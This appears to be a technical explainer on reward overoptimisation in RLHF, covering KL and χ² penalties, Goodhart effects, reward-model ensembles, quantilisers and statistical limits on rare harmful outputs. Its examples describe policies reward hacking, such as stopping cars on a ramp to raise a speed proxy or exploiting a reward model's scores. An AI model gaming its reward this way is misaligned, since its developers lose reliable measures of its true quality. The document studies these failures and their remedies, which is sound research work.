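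Hong and colleagues' bound on the total shortfall over T rounds includes a term of order Tζ²/β, where ζ is the largest error the best available reward function makes on any response. The average shortfall per round is therefore not guaranteed to fall below about ζ²/β. At β = 0.1, an error of ζ = 0.1 leaves 0.1 per round. If the reward function is wrong by 0.5 on a single harmful answer and exact everywhere else, the term rises to 2.5 per round, so the bound guarantees nothing when rewards run from 0 to 1. A further procedure could handle an unknown ζ, but Hong and colleagues leave open the case in which extreme reward errors are relatively common.

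### Rare harms

As with the shortfall in J, a bound on the average does not rule out rare harms. In the three-answer example, the harmful answer's true reward is 4 units lower than the useful answer's. A policy whose expected reward is within 0.01 of always giving the useful answer could therefore still give the harmful one once in 400 times. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, with R = 4, the χPO theorem would need about 10¹⁴ comparisons to guarantee even that 0.01 bound.

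Developers can instead sample responses from the trained model and count the harmful ones. If each response is independently harmful with probability p, the chance of seeing no harmful ones in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for testing AI evaluators, reports exact limits of 13.9% for no events in 20 trials and 5.4% for none in 54, compared with 15% and 5.6% from the 3/n approximation. A million responses without a failure give a limit of about 3 in a million, so a service that produces a billion responses could still produce about 3,000 harmful ones. A later section discusses high-confidence safety tests, which put similar limits on a cost model's scores.

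The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the judge recognises every harm, and that users send the same mix of prompts as the testers. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on certifying the risk from AI agents, warns against treating statistical certificates as unconditional safety claims, because the certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

A clean result may also reveal little. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 responses passes a test of 1,000 responses 99% of the time, so passing hardly distinguishes it from one that never gives harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result cannot be informative. A model's harm rate depends on what the scoring rule counts as harmful, so a stricter judge that also flags borderline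 answers may find enough cases to measure.

The 3/n rule also applies to training data. Suppose a harmful answer never appears in 50,000 comparisons, which contain 100,000 responses sampled from the reference model. The 95% upper confidence limit on its probability under that model is then 3 in 100,000. If the reward model scores this answer 1 point higher than all the others, the KL-optimal policy at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, and its probability can reach 40%. Under χPO's penalty, the same scoring error raises the probability to only about 0.03%.

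A few prompts can also be dangerous even when the average is low. If every response takes the same resources to produce, the analysis by Tang and colleagues favours testing more prompts with one response each, which is an efficient way to estimate an average. But *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for some prompts, harmful responses appear only after 10,000 or more samples. Its method takes 5% as many samples by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results, but the unsafe version has to produce the same kinds of harm as the original.

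*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to elicit a harmful behaviour. It finds that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts, and uses this trend to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many prompts as were tested. These forecasts go well beyond what the 3/n rule allows, but they hold only if the trend continues.

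## What happens when the reward is wrong?

Misspecification and misleading comparisons cause reward errors that more data of the same kind does not remove. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives a small example, a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The damage from such an error depends on how the error relates to the true reward and on how hard developers optimise the policy against the flawed reward.

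### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this damage. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters, the *gold* model, to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy with PPO or best-of-N sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

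With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold curves:

best-of-N: gain = d(a − b·d)

PPO: gain = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The gain falls to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks in the best-of-N formula, and at 7.4 times in the PPO formula. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than it was before training. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 responses per prompt (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

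Larger proxies and more data improved gold scores. At a given divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score, as expected from the optimality theorem, but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

DPO and similar methods produce the same humped curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold model and found that the PPO formula fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes humped curves as common for these methods. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*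 (2026), the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data ends.

A rubric, or written checklist of criteria, does not prevent it either. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on a harder set of questions peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

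Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of data allows a policy to move. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

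σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Once the divergence K reaches ln(1 + 2pM), increasing it further cannot raise this limit on the gain. If p is one in a thousand and M is 300,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising at a divergence of about 6.4 nats, where the gain is at most 3.6σ. With three million comparisons, it stops rising at 8.7 nats and 4.2σ, so ten times the data raises the limit by only 17%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a formula of this shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

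In this model, a response that nobody compared has average true reward, whatever its proxy reward. Overrating such responses can erase the policy's gain over the reference model but does not, on average, make the policy worse than the reference model. The model therefore explains why gains level off. The policy ends up worse than the reference model only if the errors favour responses that are worse than average.

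Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that is off by a constant is harmless. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite the same analysis as proof that decline is inevitable, which is too strong as a general claim.

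For KL-optimal policies, differentiating the formula for π⋆ gives an exact criterion. As 1/β increases, the expected true reward changes at the rate

Cov(r, r̂),

where the covariance is over responses from the current optimum. The true reward rises for as long as better responses tend to have higher proxy scores *under the policy that training has reached*. In the three-answer example, this covariance is positive under the reference model, reaches zero at β ≈ 2.5 and is negative just below that. A developer who checks the proxy only on the reference model's responses will miss the change of sign.

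### When noise is harmless and when it takes over

Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an error e that is independent of it. The exponential factor in the optimality formula then splits in two:

exp(r̂/β) = exp(r/β) · exp(e/β)

Since e is independent of r, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of true rewards. The KL-optimal policy has the same expected true reward as it would without the error, and the error only moves it further from the reference model. Gao and colleagues work out a related case in which the true reward and the error are both normally distributed. The true reward then rises by a fixed share of any gain in proxy reward, Var(r)/(Var(r) + Var(e)), which is half if the variances are equal. With errors like this, the true reward cannot fall as the proxy reward rises. The gold scores did fall, so those proxies must have had a different kind of error.

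*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar example, while bell curves are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimum's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The splitting argument above explains why, provided Z is finite at every β. This condition holds for a bell curve but fails at small β if the tail is exactly exponential.

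With a heavy-tailed error, a policy can gain as much proxy reward as it likes at almost no KL divergence. The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold t, raise the total probability of all responses with a proxy reward above t to c/t, and scale down the rest to make room. Those responses are each worth more than t, so the expected proxy reward rises by about c or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

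(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(r̂ > t)],

where P is the probability under the reference model. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks toward zero as t increases.

For example, suppose that under the reference model, the probability that the proxy reward exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. The probability of a reward above 1,000 is then one in a billion.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | Gain in proxy reward | KL from reference (nats) |
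|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.03 |

If the rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 would take at least 112 nats.

In every row the policy behaves like the reference model at least 99% of the time. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change the average true reward, so the enormous proxy reward comes with no real improvement. "Catastrophic" here means losing the whole benefit of training, not causing a disaster. The result also undermines the optimality theorem. For a heavy-tailed proxy reward, Z is infinite at every β, so there is no KL-optimal policy, because for any policy another achieves a higher objective. The policy that training produces then depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think training would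 be more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence than to find the policies in their proof.

**Are real reward models heavy-tailed?** Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked like bell curves, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats. That policy would gain only about 0.02 in reward.

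This is decent evidence against heavy tails within the range that the samples cover. But the responses exploited in the table have a probability of one in a billion or less, so 16,000 samples are too few to detect them. The measurements are also of the reward, not its error. If the reward is light-tailed, its error usually is too, but not always.

A bounded reward rules out the construction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the probability cannot raise the average by more than 0.01. Ordinary overoptimisation can still happen, as it does in the three-answer example, where no reward exceeds 3. Clipping a reward to keep it bounded can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. If that reward were clipped, all losses beyond the limit would receive the same reward, so the agent would have no incentive to keep a very large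 loss from growing.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to be violated in practice. They suspect this is why Gao and colleagues saw true quality decline even though reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also give a counterexample in which a little dependence is enough to cause failure. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It therefore has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward. But the highest proxy rewards go almost entirely to responses in that range with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher proxy reward eventually stops improving the true reward. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true reward approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because responses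 near the top of the range need the smallest errors to reach a high proxy reward, but it still stops improving, as they claim.

### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtain a guarantee without assuming independence. They ask only how strongly the proxy and true rewards correlate on the reference model's responses. Let ρ be that correlation, Ĝ the trained policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference model, and G its gain in true reward. Both gains are in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the reference model. Then

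G ≥ (1/ρ) · [Ĝ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

Here χ² is the coverage coefficient C(π) minus 1, twice the quantity of the same name in the discussion of χPO.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ². The proxy gain is therefore at most ρG + √((1 − ρ²)χ²), and solving for G gives the bound.

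For a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the bound guarantees an improvement in the true reward only when χ² is below 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the proxy scores are normally distributed and a policy returns only the top-scoring half of the reference model's responses. Its χ² is 1, and the bound guarantees an improvement if the correlation exceeds 0.60. A policy that returns only the top tenth has a χ² of 9 and needs a correlation above 0.81. For the top hundredth, χ² is 99 and the correlation must exceed 0.96. At lower correlations the true reward may still improve, but the bound does not guarantee it.

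Laidlaw and colleagues define *reward hacking* as training that raises a proxy correlated with the true reward but leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. They tested their approach in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journeys. A policy trained on the proxy alone stopped cars on an on-ramp to keep the motorway traffic flowing freely. In the glucose simulation, which doses insulin for people with diabetes, the proxy gives weight to the cost of insulin, while the true reward gives weight to the patient's health. In the chat task, a large reward model provides the true reward and a small one provides the proxy.

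For agents that act over many steps, the theorem concerns *occupancy*, the share of time a policy spends in each situation taking each action. A penalty on differences in actions alone can miss large differences in occupancy. For example, an insulin policy that gives slightly less than the reference policy at every step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. In the chat task, each response is a single action, so penalizing differences in actions is equivalent to penalizing differences in occupancy.

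| Training | Traffic: true reward (thousands) | Glucose: true reward (thousands) | Chat: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −48.9 | – |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | – |
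| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | – |

All the penalties prevented the collapse. In the glucose simulation, penalising occupancy was decisive, while the choice between KL and χ² made little difference. In the chat task, the difference of 0.13 between KL and χ² is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across runs with the KL penalty. The table shows each penalty at the strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer who does not know the true reward cannot tune a penalty that way.

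Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this work. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the notation above, the worst case is

G ≥ ρĜ − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − Ĝ²).

This bound is tighter than the earlier one. Any policy with a proxy gain of 1 has a χ² of at least 1. If its χ² is exactly 1 and the correlation is 0.5, the new bound guarantees a true gain of 0.50, while the earlier bound guarantees 0.27. In the three-answer example at β = 2, the true reward rises by 0.030. The new bound gives exactly 0.030 and the earlier one gives 0.026. But both bounds reach zero at the same χ², so the new one does not extend the range in which a developer can be sure of an improvement.

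That range is narrow at the correlations Liu and colleagues used. For the chat task they chose 0.4, so the guarantee ends when χ² reaches 1.19 times its smallest possible value for a given proxy gain. They picked each correlation by trying several and keeping the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. This avoids using the true reward, but it does not show that the chosen correlation is the real one.

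In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained this way had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case returns are less surprising than the competitive true reward, since the new method optimises the worst case directly. The worst-case figures also leave out episodes that enter situations the reference policy never reaches, where the worst case would be arbitrarily bad because the correlation places no limit on the true reward. Liu and colleagues report how often each policy enters such situations. They found that policies trained with the earlier method entered them less often when they gave more training to the network that estimates how far the policy has moved.

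### Averaging several reward models

Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound the loss from a different quantity, the size of the proxy's error. They compare the KL-optimal policy for the proxy with the one for the true reward at the same β. The difference in expected true reward is at most

K_β · SD(r) · (root-mean-square of r̂ − r),

where the standard deviation and the error are again averages over the reference model's responses. The constant K_β can be as large as exp(2m/β)/β, where m is the largest absolute value of either reward.

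Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the proxy has a root-mean-square error of 0.01. With the worst-case constant, the upper bound on the loss is 0.04 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 it is about 24 million, even though the true reward cannot change by more than 2. The bound is informative only when the penalty is strong. It can also be too pessimistic because it counts a harmless constant offset as error.

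The same result explains when it helps to average the scores of several reward models, known as an *ensemble*. Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume that the models are independent draws from some training process. As the number of models n grows, the policy trained on their average score approaches the policy trained on the average reward the process would produce, and the difference shrinks as 1/√n. The errors cancel if that average is the true reward, but if the models share a mistake, the policy converges to the optimum for the mistaken reward.

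If each model's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.3 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.4, the total standard deviation is 0.5. Averaging five models reduces it to 0.35 and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.303, but no number of models brings it below 0.3. Developers often fine-tune all the models in an ensemble from the same base model, which makes shared errors likely. Some ensembles also lower the reward when the models disagree, but an error that all of them share causes no disagreement. The constant K_β applies here too, so with a weak penalty even independent errors may need an impractical number of models to cancel.

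### Correcting the reward instead of restricting the policy

Penalties on divergence limit how far the policy can optimise the proxy reward but leave the proxy unchanged. Wang and colleagues object that this also suppresses useful improvements and avoids the question of which objective developers should optimise. If the reference model rarely gives a useful answer, a KL penalty discourages that answer as much as an equally rare harmful one. Wang and colleagues propose changing the reward instead.

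Wang and colleagues' method sets a limit δ on the proxy's error. For each prompt, the true reward may be any set of scores whose absolute differences from the proxy's scores, summed over all responses, total at most δ. This is equivalent to their condition on the Wasserstein distance, a measure of the distance between probability distributions. The method chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case *regret* over these possible scores, where regret is how much less reward a policy gets than the best policy for the same scores. Standard robust optimisation would instead choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward.

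The two criteria can lead to very different policies. Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 2. Maximising the worst-case reward gives each response a third of the probability. An opponent who can lower any score does the most damage by lowering that of the most probable response, so the safest policy spreads the probability evenly, even over the response that the proxy ranks last. Minimising the worst regret gives the responses 53%, 43% and 3%. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all the responses correctly and errs only in the size of its scores, the regret criterion never yields less true reward than the worst-case criterion. If the proxy's ranking is wrong, the theorem does not apply, and the regret criterion would still give the largest share to a harmful response with the top proxy score.

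The theoretical solution does not depend on the reference model. As δ grows, the policy approaches a uniform distribution over all possible responses, most of which are gibberish for real text. In practice, training limits this problem because it starts from the reference model and scores only sampled responses. The training algorithm is GRPO with a bonus added to the proxy reward, and δ increases as the policy diverges from the reference model.

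Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on a proxy that agreed with a stronger reward model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows each method at the point in training where its gold score (the score from the stronger reward model) was highest.

| Method | Peak gain in gold reward | Gain in proxy reward at that point | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
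| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Ensemble, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble, plain average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

Both ensembles and the worst-case reward did worse than ordinary GRPO, so caution about the reward does not always help. Minimising regret gave the best peak, averaged over five runs, but it did not eliminate overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues note that performance can deteriorate under all the methods when the policy moves too far. A developer also needs some measure of true quality to know when the peak has passed.

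### What developers need to know in advance

Every remedy in this section depends on some fact about how the proxy differs from the true reward.

| Remedy | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|
| Limiting the KL divergence | The divergence at which true reward peaks |
| Bounding the reward | A range that does not cut off differences that matter |
| χ² penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues | The correlation of proxy and true reward under the reference model |
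| Worst case over correlated rewards (Liu and colleagues) | The same correlation, and that the reference model covers the situations the policy will meet |
| Averaging reward models | That the models do not share their errors |
| Worst-case regret (Wang and colleagues) | The total error of the proxy on each prompt |

Developers can estimate some of these from a sample of responses with trustworthy scores, but a sample from the reference model can miss rare responses. In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.46, and the proxy is wrong only about the harmful answer. If a developer's sample contained no harmful answers, they would calculate a correlation of exactly 1, and the formula of Laidlaw and colleagues would give a penalty of zero.

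The trustworthy scores can themselves come from an imperfect model. Wang and colleagues set their initial error budget by comparing the proxy with a stronger reward model, and used that model's scores to tune the other settings. This is reasonable if the stronger model is close to the true reward, but the comparison can't reveal mistakes that both models share. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger model as their true reward, but didn't train a chat policy directly on it because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack that model as well.

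## Does staying close to a reference model rule out harmful behaviour?

However wrong the proxy reward is, the KL penalty limits how far the KL-optimal policy can raise a response's probability. The optimality formula multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β)/Z. Since Z is an average of exp(r̂/β) over the reference model's responses, it cannot be smaller than the value for the lowest-scoring response. If R is the gap between the highest and lowest proxy rewards for a prompt, then

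π⋆(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≤ e^(R/β).

The same limit applies to any group of responses, such as those containing dangerous instructions. At R = β = 1 the factor is 2.7, so a group that the reference model produces once in a million responses appears at most 2.7 times in a million. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the same group could make up as much as 2.2% of responses. In the three-answer example, where R is 3, the limit on the harmful answer at β = 1 is 20%, and its actual probability is 9.0%. At β = 0.5 the factor is 403, so the limit exceeds 100% and is useless.

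A response that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. This rarely helps with language models, because their output layer gives every token some probability. Exact zeros arise only when developers block tokens or cut off improbable ones during sampling. The ratio bound requires a finite R, so it does not cover heavy-tailed rewards, and it requires a positive β, so it does not cover training without the penalty.

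### What a KL budget allows

The ratio bound applies to the exact optimum, which training often misses. A developer may know only how far the trained model has diverged from the reference model, and that gives a weaker limit. Let q be the probability of some event under the reference model and p its probability under the trained policy. Sorting all responses into two groups, those in which the event happens and those in which it doesn't, cannot increase the divergence, so

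KL(π ‖ π₀) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The terms p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) are never below −ln 2, and −(1 − p) ln(1 − q) is never negative. Therefore

p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

If q is one in a million and the divergence is 10 nats, this bound allows a probability of up to 77%. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 76%. The table compares exact limits like this one with limits on the ratio.

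| What the developer knows | Event with q = 1 in a million | Event with q = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL is at most 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| KL is at most 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| KL is at most 10 nats | 76% | 52% |
| No response is over 22,000 times as likely | 2.2% | 0.002% |
| No response is over 10 times as likely | 0.001% | 0.000001% |

Making the event a thousand times rarer cuts the ratio limits by a factor of a thousand but barely changes the KL limits, which depend on the logarithm of q.

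At R = 1 and β = 0.1, no log-ratio exceeds 10, so the KL-optimal policy diverges from the reference model by at most 10 nats. If a developer knows that a policy is this optimum, the one-in-a-million event can happen at most 2.2% of the time, compared with 76% if the developer knows only that the divergence is 10 nats. Exact optimality therefore has some value for safety here, but a small shortfall in the objective can remove that value. A shortfall of 0.01 puts the trained policy 0.1 nats from the optimum. By the first row of the table, an event that the optimum produces once in a million times can then happen up to 1.2% of the time.

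### Capping the ratio directly

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method in 2015 that limits the ratio without a KL penalty. A *quantiliser* ranks the reference model's possible actions by proxy reward and picks an action at random from the top fraction f, in proportion to the actions' reference probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the reference model. For any harm that can be measured as a non-negative cost, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/f times the reference model's. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, picking from the top 10% can multiply the expected cost by at most 10, and from the top 1% by at most 100.

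In the three-answer example, a quantiliser with f = 0.5 gives the useful answer 98% of the time and the harmful one 2% of the time, while the KL-optimal policy at β = 1 gives the harmful answer 9.0% of the time. The quantiliser has a slightly higher expected proxy reward (1.04 against 1.01) and a higher true reward (0.92 against 0.46). Its KL divergence from the reference model is also higher (0.49 nats against 0.21), because it never gives the evasive answer.

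Taylor also proved an optimality theorem, but unlike the one for the KL-regularised objective, it allows for an unknown cost. Suppose a developer knows only that the cost is never negative and that the reference model's average cost is acceptable. In the worst case, all of the cost falls on the action whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor, so the guarantee depends only on that factor. A quantiliser gets the most proxy reward possible under a cap on this factor by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions by the full amount the cap allows.

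A commenter in the online discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that best-of-N sampling is a simple approximation of a quantilizer. It also has a ratio cap. A response's probability is at most N times its probability under the reference model, because it can be returned only if it is among the N samples. Best-of-10,000 can therefore raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to 1% at most. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 8.2 nats, and a KL limit of that size alone would allow 64%. The ratio cap holds even if training doesn't reach an optimum, unlike the cap on the KL-optimal policy.

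Developers can also impose a cap on a model that they have already trained. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, lower the trained policy's probability for a response to b times the reference model's wherever it is higher, and then rescale. Applied to the KL-optimal policy at β = 0.5 in the three-answer example, a b of 2 cuts the harmful answer from 45.5% to 3.5% and raises the true reward from −0.87 to 0.78. (The rescaling makes the final ratio 3.5 instead of 2.)

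Prinster and colleagues choose b using responses from a safe reference policy, labelled for violations. They reweight these responses to estimate the violation rate at each value of b, add an allowance for one unseen response with the worst possible loss, and increase b until the estimate reaches the user's tolerance. They prove that the expected loss is at most the tolerance plus a term that depends on how much the chosen b would change if one observation were replaced. The proof uses exact weights, which they have to approximate in practice. Because of the allowance for an unseen response, a tolerance of one in a million would require at least about a million labelled responses. The guarantee holds on average over prompts, and Prinster and colleagues note that developers may have to recalibrate if the mix of prompts shifts.

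The guarantee for quantilisers assumes that the proxy reward leaves out only costs, or that any benefits it leaves out are limited. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that the guarantee fails when the omitted benefits can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that, under the reference policy, one action in 1,000 causes a hidden loss of 1,000 and another one in 1,000 brings a hidden benefit of 1,000. These average to zero, so the reference policy looks harmless. A quantiliser with f = 0.1 may make the harmful action ten times as likely and drop the beneficial one, which gives an average hidden loss of 10. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, Carey proves that only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee.

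A limit on each decision can also fail to prevent a harmful sequence of decisions. Suppose a harmful plan takes five steps, and at each step the reference model continues with it one time in ten, so it completes the plan once in 100,000 attempts. A quantiliser with f = 0.1 that chooses between whole plans completes it at most once in 10,000 attempts, but one that chooses each step separately could complete it every time. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to many-step problems and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that the harms at different steps are independent.

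Carey tested quantilisers trained on human play in three simple games with flawed proxy rewards. In all three, the quantilisers did better on the true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, where the quantiliser picked from the top 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game that met the theorem's assumptions. Carey notes that the trained networks only approximate a quantiliser, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to them exactly.

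### A reference model that is not safe

All of these limits are relative to the reference model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often versions of OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, gave unsafe answers to the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety test. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% after the full training for following instructions and 7.6% after the full training for reasoning.

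A policy that stayed close to that base model would stay close to 39%. By the two-group inequality above, getting from 39% to 3.9% takes a divergence of at least 0.35 nats. That divergence would also allow a rise to 80%, because KL divergence does not distinguish changes that make a policy safer from changes that make it less safe. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports that weakening the penalty during safety training from β = 0.01 to β = 0.0001 raised the model's score for resisting attacks from 93.6% to 99.7%, but lowered its scores by 5.6 points on a reasoning test and 3.7 on a coding test. The paper suggests that the model may have overfitted to refusing. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) points out that when a policy is learned from a fixed dataset, staying near the policy that produced the data does not imply safety unless the data exclude unsafe situations.

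The limits also hold only for the prompts on which developers measured the divergence. Latif and colleagues trained a reasoning model with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's request, that told it to refuse harmful requests. They then tested it without that instruction, as many users of open models would run it. They point out that a small divergence measured with the instruction in place does not limit how much the rate of unsafe responses changes once it is removed.

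### Close to the imitator, far from the people

A reference model learns to imitate human writing, and developers may trust it because they trust the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this trust does not carry over to a policy trained to stay close to the reference model.

Training the imitator to copy trusted people keeps KL(people ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ imitator) small for the trained policy. For safety, developers want KL(policy ‖ people) to be small, but KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the first two don't limit the third. Suppose the people never take some action, the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times, the policy takes it 10% of the time, and all three otherwise behave alike. Then KL(people ‖ imitator) is only 0.001 nats and KL(policy ‖ imitator) is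 0.37 nats, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite.

The imitator's error matters most in situations that its training data did not cover. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program as a possible explanation of how the people act. A program that is k bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, and the imitator updates the weights as it observes more behaviour. The theorem states that once something happens that has never happened before, there is a policy that gets almost the highest possible proxy reward from then on and has only a limited total divergence from the imitator. If Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the proxy reward, the new event and a target level of reward, plus a constant, the proof gives a limit of Δ ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit. (The published statement divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which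 makes the limit looser but still true.)

The proof pairs each program with a second one that behaves identically until the new event and then maximises the proxy reward. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's. Data from before the event can't change this ratio, because both programs have made the same predictions. When the event happens, the imitator therefore still assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to people now starting to maximise the proxy reward. A policy that makes this switch adds to its KL divergence from the imitator only once, however long it goes on maximising the proxy reward. If Δ were 30, the imitator would give the switch a probability of at least about one in a billion, and the added KL divergence would be at most about 21 nats.

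More training data leaves the limit for a given event unchanged. It only makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The policy can also imitate the reference model until such an event occurs, adding nothing to the divergence between them.

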